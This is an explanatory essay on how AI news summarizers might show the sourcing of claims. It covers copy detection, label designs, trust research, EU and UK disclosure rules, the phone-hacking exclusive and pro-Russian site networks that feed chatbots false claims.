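The main experiment can't show how much this matters. For each question, a language model wrote the four reliable pages by paraphrasing a single reference answer. By the standard of the bridge story, they were all copies of one source, and the method did well because that source was right. If the reference answer had been wrong, the same agreement would have supported the wrong answer.

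A page's expected score rises with the share of claims it addresses. A short eyewitness report from the local reporter about the closure alone could therefore also score lower than a full reprint of the agency's story.

### Removing copies before a model decides

Even an imperfect detector may be worth using if it stops a language model from treating copies as confirmation. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting one-sentence claims, some true and some false, into 15,084 real news articles. Their program grouped the articles by matching words and by the test for new items. Two language models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, then judged each claim. They were given either all the reports (up to ten) or only the earliest from each group. The table shows how often they accepted the claims.

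| Claims and how they spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in real reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, in machine rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in machine rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two outlets that had agreed on the lie | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
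| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

Removing copies kept out most of the copied lies, and phi4 lost few true claims. Llama 3.2 lost more, presumably because repetition had also led it to accept true claims. When two outlets had coordinated a lie without copying each other's articles, there were no copies to remove.

With word matching alone, the program linked none of the 10,260 reworded copies, and phi4 accepted as many lies as before. When the program also used the test for new items, it linked 99% of the plain rewrites and 88% of those with invented details. It wrongly merged about 1% of the independent reports.

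The result for reprints is partly circular, because the word-matching program had found those groups of reprints. The rewrites are a fairer test, but they came from one small model and only 20 original articles, which the researchers reused for many claims. The judges also read only the inserted sentence and the outlet's name.

Most importantly, none of the lies appeared in stories that journalists had rewritten themselves, which the program recognises only 17% of the time. A summarizer that relied on this program would still pass many such stories to its model as separate reports. The experiment still shows that removing detectable copies is worthwhile, even if the resulting groups are too unreliable for counting sources.

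Metales and colleagues also tried counting without a model's judgement, by accepting any claim that appeared in two separate groups. This rule accepted only 1% of the reprinted lies, but 45% of the lies in rewrites with invented details. It also rejected the half of the true claims that had just one source.

### What the text leaves out

Metales and colleagues conclude that better detection needs evidence beyond the article's wording, such as the agency credits, datelines, ownership records and publication times that journalists use. A credit identifies agency copy, ownership records show which newspapers are likely to share stories, and a report that appears within hours of a similar one is worth checking.

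These clues don't always identify the source. In one set of 167 pairs that the program had selected as probably reporting the same event, 9 (5%) shared an agency or press-release credit. When the researchers read 40 of the pairs, they found that 7 (18%) came from the same source. Credits would have been almost no help in the British newspapers of 2006. Publication times can mislead too, since the earliest copy a program finds is often on the site of an agency's client rather than the agency's own.

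Publishers could close many of these gaps by attaching to each story a machine-readable record of where it came from. The record might name the agency and its original story, link to the press release, or state that the newspaper's own reporter interviewed the official. If the twelve newspapers and the broadcaster all listed the number of the same agency story, a summarizer could group them without comparing their text, and the broadcaster's extra facts would no longer hide that its report of the cracks came from the agency. In the experiments on language models, a plain table of outlets and original stories also helped some models judge a claim.

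The record would be reliable only if publishers filled it in honestly, and a newspaper that puts its own reporter's name on agency copy has little reason to disclose that. The record would also have to label each claim separately, because "own reporting" would be true of what the local reporter wrote about the closure but not of any line about the cracks.

Software could not detect some dependence even if every publisher cooperated. Suppose a second newspaper had interviewed an unnamed ministry official about the cracks, and he was the same man who had spoken to the agency. The two stories might share no sentences, quotations or mistakes. Both publishers could truthfully record "our own interview with an official who has direct knowledge". Only the two reporters could find out that they had the same source, by comparing names, but both had promised him not to reveal his name.

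## What could a summary tell the reader about sourcing?

Software that compared the two newspapers' interviews would find two separate reports, and an AI summarizer that then displayed "two sources" for the cracks would be wrong. If it wrote instead that two newspapers each quote an unnamed ministry official, who may be the same man, it would be right even without establishing whether he is. How much harm an error in tracing sources does therefore depends on how the summary discloses its sourcing.

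The original bridge story had fifteen reports and two claims, one about the closure and one about the cause. A summarizer could present them in at least five ways.

| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Links | The bridge is closed because of cracks. (Fifteen links follow.) |
| Number for each claim | The bridge is closed (2 independent sources) because of cracks (1). |
| Label for each claim | The bridge is closed (independently confirmed) because of cracks (copies of one source). |
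| Sentence | A local reporter saw that the bridge is closed. An unnamed ministry official told a news agency that the cause was cracks, but the agency's story doesn't mention how he knows. |
| Trace on request | The bridge is closed because of cracks. (Tapping "cracks" opens a chain: unnamed official, agency story, twelve reprints and a broadcaster's rewrite.) |

The labels come from a fixed set: one source, copies of one source, independently confirmed, original document seen, and not determined. "One source" would mean that only one report carries the claim. "Original document seen" would mean that the summarizer had opened the inspection report itself.

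| Form | If the software misses a copy | Separates the two claims | Shows how good the source is | Space | Can express "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Still true | Only if each claim has its own links | Only through outlet names | A row of icons or a long list | No |
| Number | Wrong | Yes | No | A few characters | Only as a range or a question mark |
| Label | Often wrong | Yes | Slightly | Two to four words | Yes |
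| Sentence | Usually still true | Yes | Yes | About 30 words here | Yes |
| Trace | Wrong at one step | Yes, with one trace per claim | Yes | Almost none until opened | Yes, at every step |

The label doesn't need an exact total, but it depends as much as the number does on telling one source from two, which is the hardest distinction to make. If the software fails to recognize only the broadcaster's story as a rewrite, the number for the cracks goes from 1 to 2, and the label goes from "copies of one source" to "independently confirmed". The wrong label is arguably worse than the wrong number, because "confirmed" sounds like a verdict.

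The summarizer could follow a stricter rule and call a claim "independently confirmed" only when a second reporter explains how they found it out themselves, as the local reporter does when she writes that she went to the bridge. The broadcaster gives no source of its own for the cracks, so its rewrite could no longer make them look confirmed. But some claims with two independent sources would be labeled "not determined", and readers may stop noticing a label they see everywhere.

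The labels also overlap. If the summarizer has read the inspection report, the claim about the cracks has one source and someone has seen the original document. A reader would want to know both, so a developer would have to allow two labels or decide which matters more.

The sentence needs almost no copy detection, because the official told the agency about the cracks no matter how many newspapers reprinted the story. The main risk is that the model credits the wrong source, as Meta AI did with *Le Point*. The sentence would then be false, and its specific detail would make it more convincing.

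Describing sources also makes a summary longer. The version in the table has 31 words, compared with seven for the bare statement, or 12 extra words for each claim. The median AI Overview that Xu and colleagues studied made twelve claims, so describing the source of each would add about 144 words. A summarizer could describe sources only for claims that someone might reasonably dispute, which is roughly when the Associated Press tells its reporters to attribute.

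A trace can give the reason for each step, such as "credits the agency", "same wording" or "no source given". If the program wrongly labels the broadcaster's piece as separate reporting, the rest of the chain is still correct, and a reader can see how weak the evidence for that step is. Few people would open the trace, judging by how rarely they check citations. The most useful readers might be journalists and news outlets, who would notice if the program had labeled their own reporting as a copy.

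### "At most two"

A program that groups similar reports misses copies much more often than it wrongly merges independent reports. If it finds two reports of the cracks that look separate, "exactly two of these reports are independent" is too strong. "At most two" is probably true, and would still be true if the broadcaster's piece turned out to be a rewrite.

But "at most two" gives no lower limit. A summarizer can set a lower limit only if it has evidence that someone knew the claim independently. The local reporter's visit is such evidence for the closure, so the summary can report two sources without hedging. The broadcaster's piece provides no such evidence for the cracks, so the summary should report one or two sources.

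Even "at most" is wrong when the search misses a source. If the summarizer never receives the local reporter's story, it will display "at most one" for the closure, which has two sources. The wording has to be closer to "one source in the pages we found". In the UK, a search could miss a source even within a single newspaper, because the CMA's rules for Google let publishers withhold individual pages. A newspaper could withhold its own reporting but leave the agency copy available, and the summarizer would then receive only the copy that adds no source.

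AI assistants have treated their failure to find something as evidence that it doesn't exist. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes a Perplexity answer that said the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published relevant articles. In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian site 1tv.ge about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk and concluded that, according to the site, he hadn't made one. A reader who sees "only one source" could make a similar mistake and assume that other reporters had looked for evidence of the claim and found none.

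The upper limit also counts reports rather than people. Suppose the agency's story had quoted both the official and an engineer who inspected the bridge on her own. A program that merged all the reprints into one group would show "at most one" for the cracks, even though the story contained two independent sources. To count sources, the program has to identify who is speaking in each report as well as compare the reports with one another.

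### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

A company might worry that "at most two" or "not determined" will make its product look unreliable. Research on statistics in the news gives some reason to think such labels would reduce trust only slightly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants saw figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without an indication of how uncertain the figures were. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in whoever supplied them fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

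*Paper Summary*, by the research group AI Impacts, notes that people should be less confident in an uncertain number. Likewise, if readers become less sure about the cracks when they learn that the claim rests on one unnamed official, the disclosure has worked. Van der Bles, quoted in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, warns that the alternative, reporting uncertain estimates as absolutes, may cause ill feeling if people end up feeling misled.

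Later work suggests that vague statements of uncertainty lower trust more than precise ones. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, showed Covid-19 statistics to 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source. In further experiments, an imprecise statement that uncertainty existed could lower trust in both, though the effect varied between countries and contexts. On that evidence, writing "one or two independent sources" might lower trust less than writing "sourcing uncertain".

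The comparison has limits. Most readers are familiar with a margin of error around a statistic, but a range for the number of sources would be new to them, and they might remember only the higher figure. The studies also measured trust in numbers from human institutions. When Li and Aral used colour to mark uncertain passages in AI answers, readers trusted the answers less.

Newsrooms have also tried telling readers how they reported a story. Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* (2019) describes a test with more than 1,200 participants, run by the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas with *USA Today* and the *Tennessean*. Those who read an article with a box explaining the journalist's approach rated the news organisation as significantly more reliable. The researchers also tried a box that directed readers of a partisan political story to one with the opposite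 slant, but the results were inconclusive.

The explanatory box did less well in the Center's other tests. An earlier test on a mock news site found no gain in credibility. The researchers then made the box more prominent for readers of *USA Today* and the *Tennessean*, and credibility rose. When they tried a less prominent version on readers of three newspapers owned by McClatchy, they again found no gain, wherever on the page they put the box.

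This counts against small labels, and even more against a trace that readers have to open. But the researchers wanted the boxes to raise trust in the outlet, whereas a sourcing note is meant to help readers judge a claim. A note on the cracks that made readers less sure of the official's claim, without changing their opinion of the summarizer, would serve that purpose even though it would fail by the standard of those tests.

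### Labels, principles and Google's objection

The best-known proposal for a label comes from the British think tank IPPR. In *AI's got news for you*, IPPR criticises AI companies for making "invisible editorial choices" about which news people see, and calls for clear, standardised "nutrition labels" that would show the public where AI answers come from and what shapes them. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, adds that the labels would show people how a product selects its sources, and that IPPR wants users to have a more active choice about the answers they get.

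IPPR is concerned about how a few companies choose outlets. In October and November 2025, it put 100 news queries to four AI tools and collected more than 2,500 links. On average, a single news brand received 34% of each tool's links to journalism. The *Guardian*, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, came first in both ChatGPT and Gemini, so IPPR asks how far such deals influence the answers. It also warns that smaller and local publishers, which are less likely to get deals, could lose out.

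In the bridge story, a label of that kind could disclose that the assistant relies mainly on licensed national newspapers, which would help a reader understand why the local site was missing. But the label would describe only the selection of outlets, so the claim about the cracks could carry the same label whether it had one source or five.

Food labels also have an advantage over news labels because a gram of sugar is the same in every product. AI products variously count links, articles, outlets and papers, and some call them all "sources". A standard that only stopped companies from calling links "sources" would remove one cause of confusion, and it would not require copy detection. The think tank interface also proposes nutrition labels for AI-generated content, alongside competition rules on fair ranking and attribution.

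Broadcasters and publishers have instead asked for attribution. At a congress in Kraków in May 2025, the EBU and the World Association of News Publishers promoted five principles for AI developers, including that people must be able to see and reach the original news source behind AI-generated material. FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* promotes a later campaign that summarises this principle as "Accuracy, attribution, provenance". The EBU and BBC also want attribution in an agreed format, with prominent links to the original content.

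In the bridge example, an assistant that followed the principle would credit the agency instead of the *Evening Post*. That would be an improvement, because one name would replace those of twelve newspapers. But the "original news source" is still a news organisation, and the reader needs to trace the claim one step further back, to the official. Publishers have an interest in getting credit for their work but less reason to press for that last step.

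The toolkit that accompanied the EBU and BBC's research comes closer to asking assistants to disclose how well a claim is corroborated. Under "context", it calls on them to convey how much certainty a statement warrants, and it treats an over-confident tone as a separate fault. It doesn't mention how many independent sources should make an assistant more certain, so developers have to choose the wording.

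When the CMA consulted on new rules for search, Google argued, according to the CMA, that it already has reason to credit publishers and that a legal duty to do so might worsen the user's experience and produce fewer clicks. It particularly objected to draft wording about content that makes a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google said such content was inherently hard to identify, and that it might have to display dozens of potentially irrelevant or unreliable sources.

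That is a fair objection to long lists of links, but a weaker one to disclosing where claims come from, because a system that recognised the twelve reprints could shorten the list by replacing them with a single credit to the agency. No large AI company appears to have taken a public position on whether to show how many independent sources support a claim.

### What the law requires

Current European rules require disclosure to readers when AI has produced a text, and British rules cover who gets credit. Neither requires a company to disclose whether a claim has more than one independent source.

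The duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* that companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and must mark AI-generated content so that others can detect it. Those who publish deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest must label them. The European Commission gave systems already on the market before August until 2 December to comply with the marking rules.

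The duty to label text applies only if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. An automated digest of the bridge story might therefore need a notice that AI wrote it. The notice wouldn't show that a reporter had checked the closure but nobody had checked the cracks. An editor could remove the need for the notice by approving the digest without phoning the ministry or adding any other evidence.

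The British rule deals more directly with sourcing. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and must give users a clear way to reach it. The CMA gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply with most of the rule, and three more months for the page-by-page controls. The rule covers answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based.

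Google must also explain its approach. In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA says it expects Google to publish how it identifies which content to credit, how it monitors the accuracy of those credits, and how publishers can point out mistakes. These explanations could show whether Google merges copies of the same agency story before it chooses links, but the CMA doesn't specifically ask for that in the notes.

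Under the rule, attribution should take account of "source diversity", along with design and the user's experience. That phrase could work against readers of the bridge story, because links to eight newspapers with different owners would look diverse even if all eight had bought the same story. To serve the phrase's purpose, a company would have to look for diversity in where the information came from, but the rule doesn't define diversity that way.

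The CMA dropped some of its more demanding ideas during the consultation. It removed the phrase "significant contribution", partly because it accepted that it was technically difficult to identify which sources contributed significantly to an answer. It also did not require Google to publish figures on factual accuracy, because only Google would have had to publish them and the public couldn't have compared its accuracy with that of its rivals. A legal duty to display independent-source counts would probably face both objections. The second would be stronger for counts, since the company that looked hardest for copies would show the lowest numbers.

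### The case for links alone

Someone who thinks links are enough can point out that a link makes no claim about independence, so it isn't made false when a summarizer fails to notice that one source copied another. Links also send readers to the people who did the reporting, who need the visits. They leave the judgement to the reader, and Kim and colleagues found that good links helped people reject some of an AI's wrong answers. The CMA expects attribution to help users test whether an answer is true, and accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how to design attribution.

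Most readers will rely on the summary. Fortune (2026) reported the CMA's finding that news publishers lost traffic after Google introduced AI Overviews because fewer people clicked through to the original articles. According to IPPR, people are almost half as likely as usual to click on a news link when an AI Overview is present. Many may have found what they wanted without clicking, so the drop doesn't prove that readers are worse off, but information available only behind a link will reach a minority of them.

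Readers who do click can't always check what they find. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes a ChatGPT answer about China's exports that cited Statista, a statistics site with a paywall. Copilot supported an English answer about Viktor Orbán with a five-year-old documentary in German. Even if a link to the bridge story opens, it may well lead to another reprint.

Links also can't restore a missing attribution. In "The bridge is closed because of cracks", the summarizer states an official's claim as fact, and a row of newspaper names makes that look justified. Replacing "because of cracks" with "An official says cracks are the cause" adds four words and doesn't require detecting which articles copied others. The case for links alone is good when the alternative is a doubtful count of sources, but much weaker when the alternative is attributing the claim.

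## What would a source count do to exclusives and planted stories?

If AI summarizers displayed source counts, a newspaper that had spent months on an investigation might see "one source" beside its story, while a widely reprinted press release got "six". People who spread false stories would have a reason to inflate the count. How bad this would be depends on what the summarizer counts, and on whether it only shows the count or also uses it to decide what to include.

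### Fourteen months alone

In January 2007 a British court jailed Clive Goodman, royal editor of the *News of the World*, and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator who worked for the tabloid. They had hacked into the voicemail of royal staff. The tabloid's owner, Rupert Murdoch's News International, said it knew of no other journalist who had hacked phones.

In July 2009 the *Guardian* published evidence that others had. A court had ordered the release of police files in a lawsuit against the company by Gordon Taylor, a football official. According to the files, Mulcaire had given a recording of Taylor's messages to a *News of the World* journalist, who transcribed them and emailed the transcript to a senior reporter. An executive had offered Mulcaire a bonus for a story based on the messages. Two unnamed people who knew what the police had found also told the *Guardian* that investigators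 working for the company's staff had hacked thousands of phones.

So the story had one outlet but several sources. The agency's story about the cracks also began with one outlet, but it relied on one unnamed official. The label "one outlet" would be accurate for both stories but wouldn't show the difference. Counting sources takes judgement, though. The two unnamed people relied on the police's findings, so they count as one source for the number of phones. For the claim that other journalists took part, two is a fair count, because the email and the bonus offer came from different people at the tabloid. Someone stricter might count one, since both came to light through the same police files.

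Other newspapers soon carried the story. The Irish Times' *Murdoch papers paid over £1m to silence phone-tap victims* repeats the *Guardian*'s opening almost word for word and adds the sum in euros. India's Deccan Herald ran much the same text.

The police dismissed the story within hours. The Leveson Inquiry's *Phone Hacking* later concluded that Assistant Commissioner John Yates gave the allegations too little credence simply because they came from a newspaper. "It was an article in a newspaper," he told the inquiry. News International called the allegations "irresponsible and unsubstantiated", according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. In November 2009 the Press Complaints Commission, the industry's own regulator, said it had seen no new evidence.

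A source count at that point would have shown one newspaper on one side and the company, the police and the regulator on the other. Language models like those Schuster and colleagues tested, which mostly ranked government agencies above newspapers, might well have favored the police's account. But the denials were weaker than they looked. The regulator had accepted the tabloid's assurances, according to the inquiry's summary in The Independent, and it later withdrew its report. Yates had relied on a briefing from the detective who ran the original investigation, without waiting for anyone to fetch the files from storage. A summarizer should count the sources for a denial as carefully as it counts those for the claim.

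On 1 September 2010 the *New York Times* published its own investigation. In it, Sean Hoare, a former showbusiness reporter, implicated his old editor, Andy Coulson, on the record, according to Prospect's *How Murdoch's company magicked away 31 million emails* (2024). Sharon Marshall, who had also worked at the tabloid, said she had witnessed hacking there and at other papers, according to a reprint by the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

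CJR reports that the *Guardian*'s editor, Alan Rusbridger, phoned his counterpart in New York to urge him to take up the story, and that the *Guardian*'s reporter, Nick Davies, then briefed the American team. Anything the team took from Davies did not count as another independent source. But Hoare and Marshall knew about the hacking from their own jobs, so they were independent of the police files. In the same way, the local reporter was independent of the agency whose story sent her to the bridge.

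Channel 4's *Dispatches* also investigated. When the police asked the *Guardian* for new evidence that autumn, Rusbridger replied that "three separate news organizations" had managed to uncover the story, according to Journalism.co.uk's *Metropolitan Police asks Guardian for new phone-hacking evidence*. The table counts only the outlets and people mentioned here.

| Date | Outlets carrying the story | Outlets with their own reporting | Independent sources for wider hacking |
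|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009, first report | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| July 2009, with reprints | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| September 2010 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Autumn 2010 | 6 | 3 | At least 4 |

The police opened a new inquiry on 26 January 2011 after receiving what they called significant new information from News International, according to the Leveson Inquiry's *A New Approach to the Allegations*. That July the *Guardian* revealed that the tabloid had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered teenager, and the scandal finally caused a public furore. The Los Angeles Times' *Murdoch to pay phone-hacking victims* (2012) reports that by January 2012 the police had made at least eighteen arrests and the company was paying victims.

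A count of outlets with their own reporting would have stayed at one for almost fourteen months, and readers might have dismissed the story as Yates did. A count of independent sources would have been fairer, but even a count of two would not have shown that the evidence came from the accused newspaper's own staff. A summarizer could have explained this in a sentence: "The *Guardian*, citing police files from a court case, reports that other journalists were involved; the company and the police reject this."

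Some exclusives do rest on one person. If Hoare had gone to a newspaper alone in 2009, the correct count would have been one, even though he was a named insider describing what he had seen. The objection is strongest in cases like this, because the count is correct but still makes good reporting look weak.

### Using the count as a filter

A low source count does more damage if the summarizer leaves out every claim below some minimum. Metales and colleagues simulated this with a small language model trained on 30 days of invented news. Each run had 500 true claims and 171 false ones. Half the true claims came from one source, 30% from two and 20% from three. Each false claim had one original report and ten copies, and the software had a 92% chance of recognising each copy as a copy.

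They compared several rules for accepting a claim. One required three reports, and another required two groups of reports that the software classified as separate. They also had language models judge each claim using only the earliest report from each group. The last column shows what share of the accepted claims were false. For the two counting rules, this share can be calculated from the other figures.

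| Rule | True claims accepted | Copied falsehoods accepted | Accepted claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Three reports | 25% | 100% | 58% |
| Two separate groups | 50% | 57% | 28% |
| phi4 judges one report per group | 50% | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash judges one report per group | 84% | 65% | 21% |

Both counting rules left the model with a worse mix of true and false claims than having no rule. Requiring three reports favoured the claims with the most copies, and most of the true claims had few. Requiring two groups failed because one undetected copy was enough to make a false claim look confirmed. The two-group rule also accepted every false claim whose copies were reworded or that two outlets had agreed to publish.

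The harm to true claims depended on how many of them had a single source. When one in five did, the rule of two groups accepted 80% of true claims. When four in five did, it accepted only 22%, and it still accepted more than 40% of the copied falsehoods. Removing copies before phi4 judged the claims did much less harm. Even when four in five true claims had a single source, it lowered the share accepted by less than three percentage points.

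The researchers assumed these proportions, and nobody knows what share of true news claims has a single source. The simulation also makes counting look especially bad by giving every falsehood ten copies, since a falsehood that only one website published would have failed both tests.

Showing the number is less harmful than filtering by it because the claim stays in the summary. A reader in 2009 could have seen a low count, read that the *Guardian* had police files, and taken the story seriously anyway. But the software would still make the same mistakes. More than half of the copied falsehoods would have been labeled "two sources" or higher, and half of the true claims "one". A developer could also recreate the filter unintentionally, for instance by putting claims with high counts at the top of a digest that most people don't finish.

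### Networks of sites

Some groups already publish the same false claims on many websites. The best-documented case is the pro-Russian Pravda network, which the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual language model, reports that the network has more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, counts about 150 sites and explains that the network only republishes claims from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and similar sources.

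Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which tested ten chatbots on the network's false claims in March 2025 and found that the chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time. Another NewsGuard audit that year, of false news claims in general, found a rate of 35%, up from 18% a year earlier, according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha. Sadeghi attributed the rise to chatbots answering from live search results when they would once have declined.

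Other researchers think the danger is overstated. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each, from Manchester and Bern. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning or as one side of a dispute. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for asking obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. Their test was small and ran on a single day.

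The latest figures are far higher. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. The questions were about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream outlets barely mention. These totals include answers that repeated a claim but cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all answers, which is still a lot.

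InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Demos whose results fell in between. Of the 3,000 answers it collected from five models, about one in six supported claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Another 31% used the organisation's claims without saying where they came from, and 52% rebutted them.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions and from what counts as repeating a claim. Alyukov and colleagues also dispute the cause. They found that chatbots cited the network almost only when asked about details that reliable outlets hadn't covered, and they blame those gaps more than deliberate manipulation. Sadeghi thinks the flooding is deliberate, but she too finds that chatbots do well on heavily reported events and badly where coverage is thin. The cause hardly matters for a source count, because in either case the system may find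 many pages that agree and none that contradict them.

### One origin, many sites

A summarizer could count only originating sources. The Pravda network's 190 sites republish other people's claims, so they would add nothing to the count if the software traced those claims correctly. But software misses many rewritten copies, which would make the count least reliable when someone had deliberately spread a claim.

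A description of the sources is harder to inflate than a count. GDI asked both models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it hadn't. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, with no independent verification. If another hundred sites had repeated the claim, that answer would have been just as accurate, while a count of outlets would have risen by a hundred.

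The Volnoye case also shows why a correct count isn't enough. The false claim about the town would have a count of one, and so would a true exclusive from a single insider like Hoare. Readers can tell them apart only if they know that one source is a ministry fighting a war over the territory and the other is a former employee describing his own newsroom. Naming the source gives readers something they can check, though it isn't foolproof, as Meta AI's mistake about *Le Point* showed.

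Blocking known propaganda sites is another option, but it may not remove the claims. GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites with Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, at 10 and 13, though the sample is too small to show a difference. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites.

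No major product shows such a count, so nobody knows how much effort people would put into manipulating one. The existing networks of sites grew without that incentive. A visible count of outlets would give their operators another reason to add sites, but attributing a claim with "Russia's defence ministry says" would not.

### Credit for the original

Naming the outlet that first reported a story would soften the effect of a low count and could send readers to the newsroom that did the work. The *Guardian*, which broke the hacking story, had about a tenth of the *News of the World*'s circulation and, as CJR puts it, "tenuous finances". Credit would have helped it during the months when few others were interested. CJR's *Another Guardian Scoop* (2011) points out, though, that working alone left the *Guardian* with years of reporting and contacts that its rivals lacked when they finally took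 up the story.

The newspapers that reprinted the story would lose visits, even if they had paid to publish it. News agencies could lose too, despite getting the credit, because newspapers have less reason to buy their stories if AI summaries send readers elsewhere. A summarizer could reduce that loss by crediting the agency in the text and linking to a licensed version that the reader can open. It is unclear how much revenue any of this would affect.

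A count of independent sources could encourage outlets to do their own reporting. The *New York Times* interviews would have raised the count, unlike the *Irish Times* reprint. An outlet with an exclusive would also have a reason to help competitors confirm it, as Rusbridger did when he phoned New York.

But if the summary named only the first outlet, the *New York Times* would get no credit for persuading Hoare to speak on the record. Newsrooms might also rush to publish before checking a story, and the first outlet to run a planted story would be credited for it. It would be fairer to credit each outlet for the evidence it contributed, such as the *Guardian* for the police files and the *New York Times* for the former employees.

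### When confirmation arrives

A low count does less harm to an exclusive if the count rises as soon as someone confirms the story. An AI system that answers questions can in principle update the count easily by searching again each time someone asks, but a digest sent by email keeps the count it was sent with.

In practice, new evidence doesn't always improve the answers. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reports that several models gave it misinformation about false claims and fake content both before and after it published articles on them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks may help models a great deal once they are in the training data, which can take months.

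An AI's answers can also change when the evidence hasn't. GDI asked Mistral the same question about Volnoye eight times and got answers ranging from "no evidence" to a statement that Russia had captured the town. If a source count varied like that, a reader who saw "one source" on Monday and "two" on Tuesday might think a new witness had come forward.

Dating the evidence would help readers tell the difference. In September 2010 a summary could have read: "The *Guardian* reported wider hacking in July 2009, citing police files. Two former employees have now described it to the *New York Times*." The summary would also need to record retractions. After the Press Complaints Commission withdrew its report, a summarizer should have stopped counting it as evidence against the *Guardian*.
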